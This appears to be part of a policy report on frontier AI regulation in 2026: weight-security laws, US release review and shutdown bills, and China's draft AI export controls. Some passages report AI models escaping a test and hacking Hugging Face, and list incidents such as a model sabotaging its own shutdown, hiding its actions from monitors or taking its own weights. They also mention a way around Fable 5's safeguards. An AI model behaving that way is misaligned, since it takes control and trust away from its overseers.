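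Anthropic has been more specific than most. In May 2025 it adopted a security standard meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, which is roughly SL3. The company did not claim that the standard would stop states that targeted it specifically, or the most sophisticated insiders, and these are the attackers that worry export control officials most. The announcement came a year before Mythos 5, and Anthropic may have improved its defences since then.

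### What the law requires on security

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same number BIS used in ECCN 4E091. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, their cybersecurity practices for preventing insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

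The law sets no minimum security level. A developer that described SL2 defences and kept to them would comply. The developer may also redact details that would help an attacker, which is sensible but leaves outsiders little to check.

SB 53's reporting duty has a larger gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and used it quietly, the theft would probably not cause a death or injury, or at least not one that anyone could trace to it.

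New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so it also relies on published frameworks, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists Illinois's bill among several frontier AI measures of early summer 2026. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster. An auditor could at least check whether a company follows its framework.

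Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) to require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill would count unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody came to harm. This would close the reporting gap, because the government would learn of thefts that developers now have good commercial reasons to keep quiet.

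In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress also told the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys, including model weights, and to put the requirements into contracts. The resulting standard could be much stricter than SB 53, because the department can specify the defences it wants. But it binds only companies that win the contracts, which excludes Anthropic while the Pentagon keeps Claude out of its supply chain. Congressional leaders had not released the final text of the act for fiscal year 2027 by early December.

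These rules address only theft, one of the five ways to obtain a model's capabilities. A developer with perfect security can still sell its weights to a foreign company, post them online, or serve the model to customers who distill it. Securing the weights also does not protect the knowledge used to create them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the earlier method to training techniques and design know-how, and finds 44 ways of stealing them. Some of these secrets can be shared in a short conversation or read from a screen at a glance, so limiting outgoing data does not protect them.

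### The voluntary review of June 2026

Release review was voluntary at first. Before June 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements with major developers to test unreleased models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that brought the intelligence agencies into the review process.

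The order gave officials 60 days to build two things. One was a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

- ask whether a model still under development was covered
- give the government access to it for up to 30 days
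- work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait considerably longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reports that Trump cancelled a signing planned for May 21 because he disliked the text and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

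Under section 3(c), the order's provisions on frontier models do not authorise a mandatory licence for developing, publishing or releasing a model. This protection for developers is limited, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court and leaves agencies' existing powers intact. Ten days after the order, Commerce used one of those powers, export control, to restrict Anthropic's models.

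Officials had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and on June 26 the company gave a new model only a limited release, Semafor reported. The request came before there was any agreed procedure, as the framework for choosing trusted partners was not due until August. OpenAI responded to it two weeks after the government had used its power against a competitor.

### The August framework

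On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework was complete but would not describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff went through it with companies the next day, and people briefed on the meetings described parts of it to reporters.

It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, although officials did not clearly define either phrase, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Officials encouraged developers to submit nearly finished models. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and even the developer's employees would have limited access.

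That last condition goes further than delaying the launch, because developers also use unreleased models for their own work. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that many earlier proposals had overlooked this internal use. The storage condition also makes the framework a kind of temporary security rule, since the reported terms do not cover how the developer guards the weights after the review ends.

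The White House left open-weight models out of its review framework, which explicitly does not restrict them after release. The omission is odd because open release is the one kind that nobody can undo, and a domestic review, unlike an export control, could easily cover it by examining a model while its developer still holds the only copies. The exemption does fit the administration's policy of encouraging American open models, the best of which are probably less capable than the closed models the framework covers.

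On September 29 Trump and the heads of several large technology companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, signed a broader accord. Their companies would set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and report the results to a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law, but as described it gives officials no power to stop a release.

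### Mandatory access without a veto

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the smallest step from voluntary to compulsory review. Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a developer would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The bill covers any model that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could modify to do so, and has no exemption for open weights.

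The NSA could not forbid the release. It would offer security guidance that the developer could ignore. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that a developer could launch after 21 days even if the tests were unfinished. An open-weight developer could therefore publish a model after that period even if the NSA considered it dangerous.

A developer that failed to give access would first have seven days to withdraw its model and comply. If it did not, it would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the NSA's guidance. This penalty is badly drafted because the fine could arguably keep growing after the developer handed the model over, until the NSA finished its work.

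### The Senate draft and the shutdown bill

In September three senators were negotiating a much stronger measure: Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported for Reuters that the measure would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, a decision developers could challenge in federal court. Developers would also have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks.

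Three days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. Nobody had settled what "reasonable" meant. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had published no text. It was therefore also unclear whether developers would need approval before every release or only have to stop when officials objected. This difference is critical for open-weight models, because an objection made after the weights are published comes too late.

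The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Depending on the wording, that could remove the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act to describe and follow security practices for weights. None of the reported terms would replace those duties, so the draft could weaken protection against theft while giving Congress a power over releases.

Trump suggested he would not sign such a bill, as he considered existing powers sufficient. In October, Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, proposed a separate framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She had earlier called for national laboratory scientists to test the most powerful models.

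The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) deals with emergency shutdown after a model's release. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software. The bill covers systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million, if the operator earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

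Such a company would have to be able to stop its model, cut off users and suspend suspicious accounts. The Department of Homeland Security could order it to do any of these things after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. A company that ignored an order could owe up to $20 million a day.

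Lieu's bill would not have supported the June order on Anthropic's models, because it requires an incident, not just evidence that one might happen, and Commerce acted on a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. The bill's definition of an incident also excludes events during "structured testing". OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack, which gave the bill its urgency, as part of an internal evaluation, so its lawyers could argue that the attack doesn't qualify. The department could answer that the test ended when the models got out, but Congress could easily settle the point in the bill's text.

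Under the "AI Kill Switch" bill, theft of weights by people is not a covered incident, although a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights is. A shutdown order works only on machines the company controls. Lieu accepted that the bill as written does not affect open-weight models, because users can change them however they like once the models are online (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)).

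| Measure | Binding? | Routes it narrows | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Yes, but the developer chooses its own standard | Theft | No minimum level of security |
| Defence contracts | On contractors only | Theft | Developers without a contract |
| June order and August framework | No | Remote access, which starts later | Open-weight models |
| Warner's bill | If enacted | Publication and remote access, for 21 days | No power to refuse |
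| Senate draft | If enacted | Remote access, and publication if it covers open weights | Private copies of an approved model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | If enacted | Remote access, after an incident | Copies that others hold |

A review can also slow distillation, since nobody can copy the answers of a model that is not yet available. But the reported review powers all end at the first release or soon after it. If officials approve a closed model for public use in March, the developer can send the weights to a cloud company in Brazil in April without asking the officials again. The transfer carries different risks, because reviewers may have approved the model on the basis of safeguards that the Brazilian company could remove.

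### Cost

The British institute estimates that the lead over open-weight models in hacking ability is four to seven months, so a 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of it. The developer loses more if its own researchers cannot use the model during the review.

The best answer to the complaint about a waiting period is to run the review alongside the testing a developer does anyway. This is harder under the current framework because developers are asked for models that are nearly ready. Lieu compares his shutdown bill to crash tests for cars and argues that it would not slow model development. That is a fair argument for a bill that applies after release, but it does not address delays caused by a review before release.

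Strong security costs money, and it slows research because engineers can no longer copy a model wherever they want. A uniform SL5 rule would be hard to justify for a model that a rival has already published. Legislators could tie the required security level to a model's capabilities, so that only a few models would need the most expensive protection. The thresholds in SB 53 already exempt small companies from its main duties.

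Warner's bill would also create a security risk by putting another copy of every frontier model's weights at the NSA, where it could be stolen. The NSA is better at keeping secrets than most companies, but in 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools widely believed to be the agency's. Inspectors could avoid the extra copy by testing the model on the developer's own servers.

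### Secrecy and discretion

Officials have a reasonable case for classifying the benchmark, since a published test is easy to game and a hostile state could learn from it which abilities the NSA fears most. The case for hiding the framework is much weaker. Trump's order did not classify it, and an attacker would learn very little from deadlines, appeal routes and rules for choosing trusted partners. The White House official's only answer to Axios was that the government need not broadcast everything that is unclassified.

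Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Some smaller developers told Nolan that customers might prefer "government-approved" closed models, which would turn the exemption for open weights into a commercial disadvantage.

Critics disagree about what should replace the voluntary system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and feared it would be more arbitrary than Biden's approach. Mondaq's commentary likewise predicts that participation will be nearly mandatory in practice, since a company that refuses risks damaging its reputation and drawing the attention of national security officials. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups instead wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding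 standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of strong state laws.

These positions partly overlap. Much of Thierer's complaint is about unwritten power, and a statute could limit that power by defining which models it covers, who decides and how soon. Trahan also wants a civilian agency to run the system, where people outside the security services can see and question it. But a power to block releases that is written into law would be permanent, and a later administration could use it against a company it disliked.

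Court review is the main protection against that, and its value depends on speed. Under Lieu's bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider a shutdown order. The department has five days to answer, and if it doesn't, the request is treated as refused. Asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the bill sets the court no deadline. Commerce's restrictions on Fable 5 lasted eighteen days, so a company could win its case long after the order had done most of its commercial damage. A short deadline for the court, or automatic expiry unless a judge extends the order, would give the department time to deal with a real emergency and give the company a way out of a mistaken order.

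## China's October 2026 draft controls on exporting AI models

On October 16, 2026, a month before BIS deleted the American control on model weights, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft list of 40 technologies that they want to ban from export or allow out only under license (Announcement No. 48 of 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, including the most powerful large models. The other 17 are in solar power and biomedicine.

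Officials had been discussing the idea with companies since the summer. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* relays a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting both closed and open-weight models. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* says companies reportedly warned regulators that tight controls would slow innovation and limit the use of Chinese models abroad. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, written before the draft, described options that ran from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The ministries chose something close to the lenient end of that range for open-weight models.

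### How the export catalogue works

The draft would amend China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which dates from 2001. According to the commerce ministry's July 2025 explanation of the catalogue, companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence to export restricted ones, and only have to register the contract for everything else. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the catalogue, describes it as one of China's three main export control lists. The other two cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.

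China's regulations on technology trade have long divided an ordinary licence application into two stages. The exporter first describes the proposed export, and officials have 30 working days to review it. If they approve, they issue a letter of intent, which allows the exporter to negotiate the substance of the deal and sign a contract. Officials then have another 15 working days to check the contract and decide on the licence. The two reviews can take up to nine weeks in total, not counting the negotiation.

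For some exports, the commerce ministry would instead grant an automatic licence. The exporter would still have to apply, but according to the ministry's questions and answers on the draft (2026), in most such cases it could export the technology as soon as it filed the application. Much of the draft's practical effect depends on which exports qualify.

### The 23 technologies and the test for a restricted model

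The ministries sort the AI entries into large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, goes through the technical thresholds. A large model's core technology would need an export licence if the model met any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
- the model has at least two trillion parameters
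- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Models that were trained on China's "important data" and provide services would also be restricted, and exporting a model trained on its "core data" would be illegal. Under Chinese law, core data is the most sensitive information, such as data related to national security or vital parts of the economy. The American control had no test based on training data. Such a test makes some sense, because models can memorise parts of their training data and a foreign owner of the weights could try to extract them.

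The draft's computing threshold is the same as the one BIS used in 2025, but its parameter test would also cover models well below that threshold. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each item of data, which reduces the computation needed to train them. For example, a model that has two trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them at a time, and trains on 30 trillion items would take about 1.8 × 10^25 operations by the usual formula. That is less than a fifth of the computing threshold, but China would still restrict the model because of its size.

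Rong reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The ranking condition is the hardest for a developer to plan around because a model's rank depends on which tests count and what competitors release.

The entries on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, are more detailed. An agent technology would need a licence if, for example, it could split a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks with at least 80 percent accuracy and complete 90 percent of them. Other thresholds include coordinating 60 agents at once or choosing correctly among 200 outside tools. Rong thinks that agent frameworks from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu could qualify. High-performance agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure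 would fall under the ban.

The draft also restricts some chip designs and the technology for clusters of 10,000 or more accelerator chips. A Chinese company could still sell finished chips abroad, but would need a licence to hand over the designs.

Two entries concern hacking. The ministries would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and require a licence for technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities. Both categories are hard to separate from general-purpose models, because a model good enough at programming can often write malicious code and find vulnerabilities. The developer of such a model could apply for a licence if officials treated it as an ordinary large model, but could not export it if they treated it as malicious-code technology.

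### Deployment abroad, online use and publication

The ministry considers restricted technology exported when it moves from inside China to outside it. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad therefore counts as an export, but serving it to foreigners through a website, an app or an API does not, because the weights stay in China. BIS made the same distinction in January 2025, and Lutnick's order on Anthropic departed from it seventeen months later.

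Under the draft, a student in France could use a closed model such as ERNIE 5.0 online without Baidu applying for anything. If Baidu moved the weights to its own cloud servers in Singapore to give Asian customers faster service, it would be exporting the model, but it could expect an automatic licence because the ministry considers a company's own cloud relatively low-risk. A bank in Dubai that wanted a copy on its own machines would presumably have to wait for Baidu to get an ordinary licence.

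The ministry also exempts "lightweight" deployment on a customer's own device, such as a small model that runs on a phone. It does not explain this exemption, which lets some weights leave China. A phone cannot hold a model with two trillion parameters, but a small model distilled from a restricted one could still have some of its abilities.

The draft is most lenient toward open-weight models. It excludes technology that companies have already released as open source or that researchers have published in papers, so anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro can keep using it. A future open release would count as an export and need a licence, but the licence would be automatic.

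As under the American rule, Baidu would find it easier to publish its weights than to send the Dubai bank a private copy. The benefits of open research, which the ministry says it wants to encourage, could justify this difference, but the risk of misuse could not.

Unlike the American control, an automatic licence still gives officials advance notice of a release and requires the developer to file an application, which officials could decide to process more slowly. Turning this into a real veto might take only a small procedural change, though it would be a major shift in policy.

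### Registration before the rules are final

The licensing rules are still a draft, but the ministries imposed a registration duty at once. Since October 16 anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register on the commerce ministry's website beforehand. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, and it includes exports that were already under way. Four situations trigger it:

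1. A company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for instance by selling the intellectual property.
2. A company licenses technology held in China for use abroad.
3. The technology's owner, or whoever actually controls it, becomes a foreign entity.
4. The commerce ministry notifies companies that some other kind of export must be registered.

The exporter has to name the recipient and the destination, describe the technology and its purpose, and estimate the value of the deal. It also has to work out for itself whether its technology is on the list.

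The rule about foreign owners appears to respond to Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China and then moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December 2025, Manus agreed to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would stay independent. Rong argues that the case did much to turn concern about technology leaving China into formal policy. An acquisition can give a foreign company the weights, the code and the engineers without any file crossing a border, so it could easily fall outside ordinary export licensing.

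Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at BZW Law Firm, said the duty therefore applies to cross-border investments and corporate deals as well as conventional technology transfers, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

### What the ministry wants to achieve

The commerce ministry gives safety as its main reason for the AI entries. It worries that terrorists or other malicious groups could use AI-generated malware against power networks, defence systems or government computers, and it wants AI to remain under human control. It also describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country.

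Other accounts put more weight on competition. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as China's latest move to limit transfers of technology that matters in its rivalry with Washington. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) were also fairly open about this, arguing that China used to rely on importing technology but now exports it as well and needs to prevent the outflow of its core technologies.

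The draft supports both explanations. Its entries on malware fit the safety argument well, but the licence requirement for any model in the world's top ten fits it less well, because a model can rank that high without being especially dangerous. The automatic licence for open releases is also hard to reconcile with a strict concern about misuse. The ministry seems most worried about losing control of Chinese companies and their unpublished technology.

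### Comparison with the American control

The Chinese draft has no equivalent of the American country tiers. The licence requirement applies to every destination, and the ministries published no list of favoured or barred countries. However, the ministry promises "more convenience and support" for exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed, when the exports are for building AI capacity, sharing technology or writing common rules. Membership could therefore come to work like a favoured tier, although a country can apply to join an organisation more easily than it could get onto BIS's list of 18 allies.

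| | American control (January 2025, since removed) | Chinese draft (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Closed weights trained with 10^26 operations or more | Core technology of models over any one of three thresholds, or trained on sensitive data |
| Destinations | Licence for all, with an exception for companies from listed allies | Licence for all, with easier treatment for some exports to one organisation's members |
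| Refusal | Presumption of denial outside the top tier | Outright ban for some entries; officials' decision for the rest |
| Developer's own sites abroad | No licence application in most countries, if the site was secure | Automatic licence for a company's own cloud |
| Remote access | Not covered | Not covered |
| Published weights | Excluded, and no permission needed to publish | Excluded once public; automatic licence for new releases |

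The American threshold rose automatically as open-weight models improved, but under China's draft a model above 10^26 operations would stay restricted until the ministries amended the catalogue, even if dozens of better models had appeared. The commerce ministry says it will remove outdated technologies promptly, but it has revised the catalogue only a few times since 2001.

BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights that foreign developers trained on American-controlled chips. The Chinese test depends on technology leaving China, so it may not cover a model that a Chinese company trains from the start in a Malaysian data centre. The company would probably still have to export some training methods, and those might need a licence. This could still be a significant gap, because Chinese developers rent so much computing power overseas.

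### Reactions and the first registrations

The earliest evidence of how the ministry will use its new powers came on October 22, when Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account said that companies can continue commercialising their products "as usual" (quoted in Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

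Registration in six days is fast and should reassure other developers. But state-linked media with an interest in calming foreign customers announced it, and registration is easier to complete than a licence application. The case does not show how officials would treat an open release with unusually strong hacking abilities.

Foreign companies that build on Chinese open-weight models had been worried since the summer. Gradient Flow did not expect the models to disappear, but advised readers to keep a backup provider and to stop assuming that Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek would release downloadable weights immediately for every future model. The draft makes the worst case less likely, but the advice still mostly holds. A company can keep a model it has already downloaded, but it would miss the improvements and security fixes in any later release that was held back.

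China also has a strong reason to keep allowing open releases. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that China cannot accumulate computing hardware as the United States does, and compensates by publishing models that developers around the world improve. If China restricted open releases, it would lose some of that help while American chip controls remained in place.

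Wendy Cutler, an American trade expert, saw the draft as a sign of how fragile the US-China trade truce was, and warned that Washington might soon retaliate with its own restrictions. The two governments had only recently agreed to start talks on AI, after President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States. Leonhard Xu of Sinolytics, a Berlin consultancy, noted that export control in most cases does not mean an export ban, and expected a full assessment of the draft's effects to take time.

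The public could comment on the thresholds and the automatic licences until November 15. Until a final catalogue takes effect, a Chinese developer has to register the export of a listed model but does not need a licence under the new entries.
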